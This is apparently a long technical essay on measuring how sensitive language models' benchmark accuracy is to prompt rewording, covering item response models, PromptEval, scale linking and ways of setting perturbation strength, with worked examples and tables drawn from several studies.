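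The understatement can be large with realistic items. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that handle images and text, fitted a separate baseline for each item and found that they had a variance of about 2.7 on the logit scale. With that variance, a shift of 0.5 logits on every item would appear as a shift of only about 0.36 logits when calculated from the overall rate.

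### How PromptEval fills in an incomplete table

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used this model to estimate how a language model's accuracy varies over a hundred or more prompt templates without running every template on every item. Its method, PromptEval, first chooses which cells of the item-by-template table to evaluate. At each step it picks a template with the fewest results so far, then, from the items not yet run with that template, one with the fewest results. After evaluating the chosen cells, it fits θ and β to them by logistic regression.

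In the basic version, every template has its own θ. Other versions predict θ from features of the template, such as colons and line breaks, or from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text. Results from similar templates can then improve the estimate of θ for a template with few results.

The last step combines observed results with predictions. Suppose a template has been run on 10 of 100 items and got 7 right, and the fitted model predicts an average success rate of 62% on the other 90. The estimated accuracy is 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.62, or 62.8%. Results from other templates help estimate how difficult each item is, so if those 10 items were unusually easy, the predictions for the other 90 would be lower. A simple average of the template's 10 results does not adjust for difficulty.

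Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on three benchmarks, including MMLU, where they ran 15 open models with 100 templates on each of the 57 subjects. For an average subject, 200 evaluations are 0.81% of the full table, or two answers per template. That was enough for an accurate estimate of the median template's accuracy, but estimates for the best and worst templates usually needed more. On MMLU, PromptEval could accurately estimate the 5th to 95th percentiles of accuracy across the 100 templates with about as many evaluations as it takes to run two templates in full.

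The PromptEval paper also varied the instructions given to a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, as it graded four other models on AlpacaEval 2.0. With about 2% of the possible evaluations, simple averaging misestimated the distribution of win rates by 6.5 to 7.7 percentage points on average. The basic version of PromptEval was off by 1.7 to 3.1 points, and the version with embeddings by 1.2 to 1.4.

PromptEval's efficiency depends on having many templates. When Polo and colleagues kept only a fifth of them, it still beat simple averaging, but by less. Their proof that the estimates converge on the true values also assumes that the fitted model is correct.

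### From saving evaluations to scoring sensitivity

Polo and colleagues built PromptEval to reduce the number of evaluations needed, not to make sensitivity comparable between datasets. It outputs ordinary accuracies, and if the table is complete, these are the accuracies we already had. A spread calculated from them has the same ceiling as any other spread of accuracies. Using θ itself as a comparable sensitivity score is a further step, and it depends more on how well the model fits. Errors in predicting single cells can cancel when we average over items, but a variant's θ means little if the variant doesn't shift the items by a common amount.

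Polo and colleagues' own MMLU results give some reason to doubt that each template has one effect on every item. If it did, the same templates should do best in every subject, apart from noise. But when they compared template rankings across subjects, the highest Kendall's W for any of the 15 models was 0.45 out of 1, for Gemma-7B-it. Most models also had an average spread across templates of about 10 points within a subject but a much smaller one over all of MMLU, as we would expect if templates help in some subjects and hurt in others.

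The closest work to the further step is *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), which fits an item response model to the ratings that judge models give on a scale. Each graded response has a latent quality that is the same under every prompt, while each of four prompts (the original and versions with typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms) has its own thresholds and discrimination, meaning how sharply its ratings separate good responses from bad ones.

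They calculate how much the latent quality varies among responses with the same rating, and then how much this figure changes from prompt to prompt. A coefficient of variation below 0.1 counts as consistent. They don't compare the fitted prompt parameters between judges, because these don't always describe the same scale. A judge that only gives ratings of 3, 4 and 5, for example, provides no data for the lower thresholds, so its parameters can't be compared with those of a judge that uses all five ratings.

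This score can miss an obvious kind of sensitivity. Suppose a paraphrase makes a judge one point stricter on every response, so that ratings of 2 to 5 become 1 to 4. The same responses still share a rating, so the shift doesn't affect the score. A many-facet Rasch model would detect the shift because it estimates each rater's severity in logits. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits such a model to human and machine raters, and one could treat each prompt as a rater.

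Among studies of benchmark questions, Messing's MMLU experiment comes closest to estimating prompt effects with an item response model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* also fits the model on the logit scale, where the prompt terms account for 6.1% of the variance instead of 2.7%. Both fits use the same answers, so the difference comes entirely from the scale.

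A score based on θ would also be imprecise with a small prompt set. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulated studies with three phrasings of a judge's instructions, and the estimated variance due to phrasing varied widely between studies. Even with ten prompt variants and no other noise, the estimated variance of θ would have a standard error of about 47% of the true variance if the effects are normally distributed.

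### Fitting the model to benchmarks A and B

The gaps calculated earlier from overall accuracy, 1.85 logits on A and 0.81 on B, would be the correct differences in θ if all the items on a benchmark were equally hard for the model. If they were, only about 18% of the items on A and 0.2% on B would have the same result under all ten variants, but 80% do on both benchmarks.

Letting the items differ in difficulty doesn't give a usable estimate either. The model can fit the items that are always right by making them extremely easy, and those that are always wrong by making them extremely hard, so neither group helps show which variant is better. The estimate therefore depends on the 20 unstable items, which go from always wrong to always right. No finite shift in θ can produce that change, so the estimated gap grows without limit on both benchmarks.

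With less extreme data, the estimate is finite. Suppose the model answers the unstable items correctly 70% of the time under variants 1 to 5 and 30% of the time under variants 6 to 10. The estimated gap is then about 1.7 logits on both A and B, because the 80 stable items again do not affect it. By this method, the model is equally sensitive on both benchmarks.

Many analyses instead assume that item difficulties follow a normal distribution, which gives the stable items some influence. In the original example, the gap in logits still grows without limit, but its ratio to the standard deviation of the difficulties settles at 0.97 on A and 0.51 on B, so the model again looks more sensitive on A. This happens because a normal distribution has most of its items in the middle. A small shift changes 20 items out of 100 between 60% and 40% accuracy, but the same change between 95% and 75% takes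 a bigger shift because the items are sparser there. The adjustment for difficulty therefore depends on an assumption about how many borderline items a benchmark has at each level of accuracy.

None of these versions describes what happens in the example. The Rasch model shifts every item by the same number of logits, but on A and B the prompt changes 20 items and leaves 80 alone. To allow for this, we need an item-by-prompt interaction:

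logit(probability of success) = θ − β + γ,

where γ has a separate value for each combination of item and variant. Without γ, effects in opposite directions cancel, as they do in the spread, and the Rasch model treats the changes on individual items as coin flips.

The interaction makes the model realistic but much harder to estimate. With one run per cell, there are as many γ values as results, so we can't tell an interaction from chance. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for a single language model, an item's difficulty is only its success rate written on another scale. Any separation of prompt effects from difficulty comes from the structure we impose on the table. Repeated runs help, and so does assuming that the γ values come from a common distribution and estimating only its variance.

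A less flexible option is the two-parameter model, which multiplies θ − β by a discrimination for each item, so that some items respond more strongly than others. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) treats language models as test-takers and counts safe responses as correct. Discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten within each of its eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch assumption of equal discrimination on all of them. If items differ this much in how they respond to a change of model, they may well differ in how they respond to a change of prompt. But a positive discrimination changes the size of an effect but not its direction, so this model can't represent a rewording that helps on some items and hurts on others. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) represents the equivalent pattern across language models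 by placing models and items in a shared space, where a shorter distance means a higher chance of success. The same method could place prompts near the items they suit.

### Objective questions and questions about beliefs

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, July 2026) directly tests whether the effect of rewording differs between datasets. It compares three datasets of objective questions (MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench-Easy) with three that ask for opinions or values (the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey). The study applied seven kinds of prompt change to models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at a temperature of zero.

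For each item and kind of change, the paper calculates the share of variants that gave the most common answer. It then fits a binomial regression to predict whether a variant gives the item's most common answer, using generalised estimating equations to allow for repeated results on the same item. Regressions of this type normally work in logits, though the paper doesn't name the scale. Unlike an item response model, this regression has no difficulty parameter for each item, and it predicts agreement rather than correctness.

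Average consistency was 0.849 on the objective datasets and 0.787 on the belief-style ones. The last column below converts the published averages into logits.

| Kind of change | Objective | Belief-style | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 15.7 | 0.66 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 | 13.0 | 0.87 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 5.7 | 0.35 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 5.0 | 0.65 |
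| Spelling errors | 0.938 | 0.917 | 2.1 | 0.31 |
| Logically equivalent wording | 0.943 | 0.928 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

Kamal and colleagues report that the gap between the two types of question, measured in percentage points, is largest when the order of the options changes. In logits, the gap is largest for changes of format, and it is about as large for paraphrasing as for reordering. On either scale, the gap varies a great deal between kinds of change. They also find a highly significant interaction between dataset and kind of change (χ² = 588 with 30 degrees of freedom). A model with only one effect for each dataset and one for each kind of change would not fit these results.

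The test statistics don't measure effect size. The χ² for the kind of change is 1,147 on the World Values Survey and 97 on MMLU, but χ² also grows with the number of items, which the paper doesn't report. The paper presents these figures as results for each dataset, but they are identical to the ones it lists for Gemma alone. The pattern is different for Qwen, which has a higher χ² on ARC (1,007) than on any of the belief-style datasets.

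The consistency scores for reordered options are suspiciously low. On an objective question, the most common answer is at least as common as the right one, so average consistency can't be lower than average accuracy. A consistency of 0.485 would mean that the models got fewer than half of the objective questions right when the options were reordered. Weak models might do that badly, but the paper doesn't clearly describe converting reordered answers back to the original options, as it does for substitute labels. If the comparison used only the letters, a model that always chose the same option by its content would look inconsistent.

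Even without these problems, the study couldn't show whether belief-style questions are more sensitive at equal difficulty, because such questions have no right answers and so no difficulty in the usual sense.

### Why a logit on one benchmark may differ from a logit on another

Item response models fitted separately to two benchmarks produce two different scales. The zero point of each scale is arbitrary, since adding 1 to every θ and every β leaves all the predictions unchanged. This doesn't affect sensitivity, which depends only on differences in θ. Sensitivity does depend on the size of the unit, so if the items on one benchmark discriminate twice as sharply as those on another, the same underlying change in the model being tested produces twice as large a difference in logits on the first benchmark. Separate Rasch models can't reveal this, because they fix the discrimination at 1 for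 both benchmarks.

Exam boards have this problem when they compare exams from different years, and they solve it by linking the scales through items that appear in both exams or people who sit both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses language models as the common test-takers and adjusts the scale of each subset of a benchmark until the models' overall performance matches. Linking is much easier with models than with people because every model can answer every item.

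Suppose we run twelve models on A and B with the clean prompt, and their abilities have a standard deviation of 2 logits on A and 1 on B. Linking would count one logit on B as two on A. The prompt effect of 0.81 on B would become 1.62 on A's scale, close to the effect of 1.85 on A, and most of the difference between the benchmarks would disappear.

The linked score is fairly easy to interpret because it compares the effect of rewording a prompt with the effect of switching to a better or worse model. (Zhuo and colleagues made a rough comparison of this kind between PSS and the difference between two sizes of Llama.) But the score depends on which models we choose. If the twelve models happen to be almost equally good at B, even a small prompt effect will look large there. Linking also assumes that the two benchmarks measure the same ability. If A tests general knowledge and B tests mathematics,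 the models may rank differently on the two, in which case rescaling cannot make their abilities match.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated item difficulties from 12 models, then repeated the estimate 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The difficulties remained stable, which is some reassurance about using small groups of models. But this is a mild test, because the remaining 11 models may share whatever makes the group unrepresentative.

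The common models should also cover a wide range of ability. For MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) identified the most informative half of the items at a given level of model ability. Only about 38% of the most informative items for fairly weak models were also among the most informative for fairly strong ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A group of weak models would therefore set the scale mostly with items that provide little information about strong models.

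Instead of common models, we could use anchor items, adding the same 30 questions to benchmarks A and B and running them with the same prompt variants. We would then check whether each variant affects the rest of A more than it affects the anchors, and do the same for B. This works for changes to the instructions or format, which apply equally to every question, but not for paraphrases or typing errors in the question itself, because those would differ between the anchors and the other items. The anchors must also behave the same way in both benchmarks, which they may not if each benchmark puts its own solved examples in the prompt.

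Fitting one model to both benchmarks, with a single θ for each prompt variant, would put everything on one scale, but it would assume that the variant has the same effect on A as on B, which is what we wanted to find out. Allowing θ to differ between the benchmarks removes that assumption, but the scales then need to be linked again. Neither common models nor anchor items can make a single θ summarise an item-by-prompt interaction. On benchmarks like A and B, where most items don't respond to the prompt at all, even a perfectly linked scale would therefore measure an average shift that no item undergoes.

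## Adjusting for how strongly the prompts were altered

Linking two benchmarks puts their logits on one scale, but it can't correct for a study rewording its prompts more drastically on one benchmark than the other. Suppose we rerun the invented benchmark A with gentler rewordings, and only ten of the 20 unstable items now fail under variants 6 to 10. The spread falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and PSS from 0.111 to 0.056, although the model and the questions are the same. A sensitivity score therefore depends on the prompt set as well as the model. To compare scores from different prompt sets, we have to allow for perturbation strength, which is how far the variants depart from the clean prompt.

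### Steady under one kind of change, fragile under another

*Brittlebench* sorts its 15 kinds of change into four categories. Word-level changes include typos, split words and missing stop words (common words such as "the"). Padding adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional appeal. The fourth category is paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote. The table covers five of the eight models. It shows how many points of accuracy each lost under the most harmful change in each category, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

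| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Of all eight models, GPT-5 lost the least under padding and the most under paraphrasing. Llama 3.1 8B lost the most under padding and nothing under paraphrasing. Llama would therefore look steadier than GPT-5 in a study that only paraphrased its prompts, but less steady in one that only padded them.

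Quotation marks account for Llama's entire 21.6-point loss, since five spaces or line breaks at each end lowered its accuracy by less than 4 points. When the prompt also contained solved examples, the quotation marks lowered accuracy from 33% to 11%. That is less than half the accuracy of random guessing on four-option questions, so the scoring program probably failed to find an answer in many responses.

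The categories aren't equally strong by design. The typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of an error, while padding adds ten characters however long the question is. Taking the worst result in each category also favours categories with fewer kinds of change, and the word-level category has six kinds while the others have three each. If we average over the kinds instead, Llama 3.1 8B loses 9.5 points under padding and 5.8 under word-level changes, a much smaller gap than when we take the worst result.

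### More typos, more quotation marks

*Brittlebench* varied the number of typos and padding characters in prompts for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B to see how accuracy losses grow as the alterations get stronger. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos accumulated. Extra spaces and line breaks often had little effect or made accuracy fluctuate slightly, while quotation marks caused sharper drops when many were added.

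Character count is therefore a poor measure of strength, even when padding is the only alteration. With the default padding of five characters at each end, Llama 3.3 70B lost 6.7 points with quotation marks and 3.2 with spaces, but gained 0.3 with line breaks. The effect of a given character also depends on the rest of the prompt. Line breaks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 3.3 points when the prompt had no solved examples and by 20.3 when it had some.

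We also can't add up the strengths of separate changes. When Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with two changes applied in sequence, some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change did alone. Reversing the order could change the result substantially.

The category that lowers accuracy more can differ between datasets. Padding lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 44.6 points on the GSM8K mathematics problems and by 6.5 on HumanEval's programming problems. Word-level changes lowered it by 14.9 points on GSM8K but by 36.3 on HumanEval, from 37.2% to 0.9%. Models often copied the damaged words into their code, which then failed to run even when the logic was right.

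### Did the questions keep their meaning?

A large loss is evidence of sensitivity only if the altered question still has the same answer. When GPT-5 checked 2,400 altered questions for *Brittlebench*, it flagged five (0.2%) as no longer leading reliably to the same answer. Typical failures came from splitting "greater than" or deleting a word such as "of" from a relation between quantities.

The true failure rate may be higher. GPT-5 agreed with the human experts on 94% of the questions both judged. If it flagged as few questions in that sample as it did overall, most of the disagreements must be questions that only the experts flagged, so the failure rate by the experts' judgment would be near 6%. The changes checked included typos, which lowered most models' scores by 7 to 10 points, so spoiled questions could explain a noticeable part of that drop.

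The check covered only the six multiple-choice benchmarks. On HumanEval, the exact spelling of a function name is part of the task, so a typo that would be harmless in a science question can change what the model has to write.

Three experts rated the quality of the paraphrases on a five-point scale, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5. But a paraphrase can keep the meaning and still be easier or harder to understand. All three kinds of paraphrase raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, by 1.8 to 3.2 points. *Brittlebench* suggests that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Checking for preserved meaning screens out invalid variants, but it doesn't measure how strongly the valid ones alter the prompt.

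### A ladder with five levels

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) used a language model to generate altered versions of 100 school mathematics problems. The alterations fall into seven families, each with five levels of severity. Six families leave the right answer unchanged: paraphrases, typing noise, formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model being tested should decline to answer. Automatic checks accepted 4,473 of the 5,673 candidates.

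The study measures the magnitude of a change by comparing the characters of the original and altered texts:

magnitude = 1 − 2M/T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. Magnitude is 0 for an unchanged prompt and approaches 1 as the texts lose all resemblance. For five of the families, it also determines the level. If the generator aimed for level 3 but the result only differed enough for level 2, the test counts as level 2.

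Two scores then summarise the results. Stability is accuracy with each test weighted by its magnitude:

stability = sum of (correctness × magnitude) / sum of magnitudes.

The collapse point is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's clean accuracy. A model whose accuracy never falls that far has no collapse point.

Weighting by magnitude changes less than one might expect. The formula is equivalent to

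stability = accuracy + (covariance of correctness and magnitude) / (average magnitude).

If a model's failures are unrelated to magnitude, the second term is zero and stability equals the model's accuracy on the altered prompts, so it still depends on how hard the dataset is. For example, if variant 6 is the only altered prompt and has the same magnitude on every item, stability is 0.75 on A and 0.40 on the invented benchmark B.

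The collapse point adjusts for clean accuracy by using the relative loss. Suppose each extra level of severity lowers the model's accuracy by another 4 points on both benchmarks.

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Collapse threshold | Collapse point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 95% | 91% | 87% | 83% | 79% | 75% | 76% | Level 5 |
| Benchmark B | 60% | 56% | 52% | 48% | 44% | 40% | 48% | Level 4 |

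The model collapses earlier on B even though it loses the same number of points at every level. The collapse point therefore depends on the same assumption as the performance drop rate, that equally robust models lose equal shares of their clean accuracy.

### What the ladder found

Golsefid tested four models. The table gives stability for the six families with unchanged answers, followed by the collapse point if there was one.

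| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrases | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Typing noise | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 (level 2) |
| Formatting | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 (level 1) | 0.73 |
| Extra background | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 (level 3) | 0.78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 (level 5) | 0.74 (level 5) | 0.69 (level 2) | 0.56 (level 4) |

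One overall score would hide how a model's performance varies with the type of alteration. GPT-4o-mini handled typing noise well but did badly when the prompt contained irrelevant sentences. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model on clean problems, had the opposite pattern.

Collapse points are harder to compare across families because each family has its own bands of magnitude, so level 2 typing noise and level 2 paraphrasing can involve very different amounts of change. The level of a conflicting instruction depends on how forceful it is, from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command. But its weight in the stability score depends on how much text it adds, so a long polite suggestion can count for more than a short command.

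The unanswerable questions are the clearest example that a level does not necessarily measure how strongly a prompt was altered. Their five levels are five types of question, such as missing information (level 1) and an impossible premise (level 5). Across all families, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98% on clean problems to 65% at level 5. Golsefid traces the general drop at level 5 to the impossible premises, which o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini recognised only 7% to 8% of the time. If that type of question had been placed at level 1, the drop would have appeared there instead.

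Chance can also produce a collapse. Except for the smaller unanswerable family, each family averages roughly 120 tests per level. Suppose GPT-4o-mini's true accuracy were 75% at every level in one family, above its threshold of 71%. Each measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 4 points, so if the levels were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the five measurements would fall below the threshold. Requiring two consecutive levels below the threshold, or fitting a smooth curve through all five, would make the collapse point more reliable.

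### Three ways to equalise prompt sets

A simple way to alter two prompt sets equally strongly is to keep the edit distance between original and altered prompts the same for both. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. In *SALMAN*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it to test a score that predicts which texts a model handles least stably. They altered the 1% of texts with the best scores and the 1% with the worst, keeping the edit distance the same for both groups.

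The models' representations still changed more for the fragile group than for the stable one. On SST-2 film reviews, the average cosine similarity between GPT-2's representations of the original and altered texts was 0.999 for the stable group and 0.915 for the fragile one (1 means the representations point in the same direction). For LLaMA-2 7B, the averages were 0.987 and 0.916.

Cheng and colleagues treat the remaining difference as fragility, which is reasonable if edits of equal distance disturb the text equally. But changing "not bad" to "now bad" reverses the meaning with one edit, the same number it takes to misspell "cinema". If one group of texts contains more words like "not", matching edit distance will make the model look less stable on that group even if it handles both groups equally well.

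A second method fixes the share of the text that may change, called the budget. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways, using the same rates for each. They measured how much GPT-2's continuation of each text changed, from 0 (identical) towards 1. They also measured the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well and was 3.92 on clean text.

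| | Change in output at 5% | Negative log-likelihood at 5% | at 30% | at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 6.10 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 4.67 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 4.37 | 6.02 | 6.93 |

At a 5% alteration rate, random character changes raised the negative log-likelihood about seven times as much as synonym substitutions did, partly because the rate counts characters in the first case and words in the second. Changing 5% of characters alters about 23% of five-letter words, while changing 5% of words alters only 5% of them.

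The third method avoids choosing a single strength by averaging over several. Yadav and colleagues used nine kinds of noise in their comparison of diffusion and ordinary language models. They applied five character-level kinds at rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and four word-level kinds at 10%, 20% and 30%, which makes 32 conditions. To summarise a curve of relative loss against noise rate, they define the area under it:

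area ≈ sum over noise rates of (relative loss × width of the step between rates).

Their main results instead use the plain average over the 32 conditions. Twenty of these are character-level, and character noise did more damage than word noise, so weighting the two types equally would have lowered the average.

Averaging can also hide which strengths of alteration cause the loss. In this invented example, two models have the same average loss and the same area under their curves (0.055, joining the points with straight lines from zero).

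| Noise rate | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative loss, first model | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Relative loss, second model | 5% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 20% |

Users who make few typos would lose four times as much accuracy with the first model as with the second. If the study had stopped at a noise rate of 10%, the first model's area would have been three times the second's. The full curve is more useful than the area, and two studies' areas are comparable only if the studies cover the same range and kinds of noise.

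### Distance is a poor guide to difficulty

All three methods assume that equal distances, or equal rates of noise, make prompts about equally difficult. Chan and colleagues' results are strong evidence that this assumption fails when comparing different kinds of change. At 5% noise, random characters did more harm than random tokens, but at 30% and 50% they did less. The negative log-likelihood for random characters fell between 30% and 50%, although the generated text kept moving further from the original.

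The same study also replaced tokens at identical positions, either at random or with alternatives chosen to make the text as hard as possible for the model to predict. The hard-to-predict replacements changed the output more in all six models tested, so two prompts can have the same number of edits in the same places and still differ in difficulty. These experiments measured how the models predicted and continued ordinary text, so they don't show how large the differences would be in benchmark accuracy.

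In *Brittlebench*, adding ten quotation marks to questions halved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, while paraphrasing them slightly improved it. Yet by Golsefid's formula, the quotation marks would have a magnitude of only 0.024 in a 200-character question, compared with about 0.5 for a paraphrase that kept only half of the characters in matching order. Changing a single character can also affect accuracy, as in Sclar and colleagues' formatting tests.

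Another problem is that the magnitude depends on prompt length. Adding 100 characters gives a magnitude of 0.20 when the original prompt has 200 characters but 0.02 when it has 2,000. The same irrelevant sentence would therefore count as a strong change on a benchmark of short questions and a weak one on a benchmark of long documents, even if it affected the model equally on both.

Altering the same share of words in every prompt can still affect some datasets more than others. Suppose we damage 5% of the words at random, and a model fails whenever a word it needs is damaged. A question that depends on two words has about a 10% chance of failure, and a question that depends on ten has about a 40% chance. A benchmark of multi-step problems would therefore look more sensitive because its questions have more essential words. We could instead match the number of essential words damaged, but someone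 would have to identify those words in every question.

Distances based on meaning aren't obviously better. For every change except paraphrasing, *Brittlebench* compared embeddings of the original and altered questions, and the cosine similarity averaged 0.962. By this measure, nearly all the changes were small, although some lowered a model's score by a few tenths of a point and others by more than 20 points.

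### Defining strength by its effect

If distance doesn't predict difficulty, we could define a prompt set's strength as the average loss it causes across many models. Like effective robustness, this lets us compare models but not benchmarks, because dividing the typical loss by the strength always gives 1. In the earlier example, typical models lost 15 points on A and 30 on B, so the altered prompt would count as twice as strong on B, and the typical adjusted loss would be 1 on both.

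Measuring an alteration's strength by its effect on people would avoid the circularity. Researchers could record how often readers get each altered question wrong, or how much longer they take to answer it, and match prompt sets on those figures. This would suit typos and unclear paraphrases. It would be less useful for changes to quotation marks and line breaks, which hardly slow a human reader but can halve a model's accuracy. Those changes would be rated as having almost no strength, so any accuracy lost to them would count as sensitivity, which seems right for a user who expects the model to ignore them.

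### Sampling from the prompts people write

The alternative to equalising strength is to decide whose prompts the score should describe. An evaluator could choose a population, such as customers who type questions into a bank's support chat, and draw variants, whether mild or harsh, in proportion to how often those customers use them. The average loss across these variants would then estimate the loss those customers experience, and PSS would estimate how often two randomly chosen customers with the same question get different outcomes.

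The choice of which population of prompt variants to average over can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose each kind of change has the same effect as in *Brittlebench*, using its freest kind of paraphrase. If 90% of the variants were paraphrases and 10% contained typos, GPT-5 would lose about 5.0 points on average and Qwen3-8B about 1.2. If half were paraphrases and half came from software that adds rows of quotation marks, GPT-5 would lose 2.7 points and Qwen3-8B 8.4. Each comparison is correct for users whose prompts vary in that way, and interpreting it requires no adjustment for edit distance.

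An evaluator comparing datasets must also decide whether the population may differ between them. People probably write mathematics questions more carefully than casual trivia questions. Sampling each dataset's own users would show how much wording matters in practice, but the difference between the datasets' scores would then reflect both the users' habits and the model's sensitivity. A researcher who wants to measure only the model's sensitivity would have the same people reword questions from both datasets under the same instructions.

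Suitable prompts are difficult to collect because chat logs contain few sets of differently worded questions with exactly the same answer. Evaluators would usually have to ask people to write them. Language models can produce paraphrases more cheaply, but these may not resemble what people write. *Brittlebench* found its machine-written paraphrases mostly harmless, but it cites 2024 work by Sun and colleagues in which human-written rewordings of instructions consistently lowered performance.

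Small samples also miss rare but damaging prompts. If 1% of users paste their questions in a format that makes the model fail, a random sample of 12 variants has only an 11% chance of including that format. Evaluators can include more of the rare formats and weight each result by how common the format is among users. They need a reasonable estimate of those frequencies, which will change as the product and its users change.
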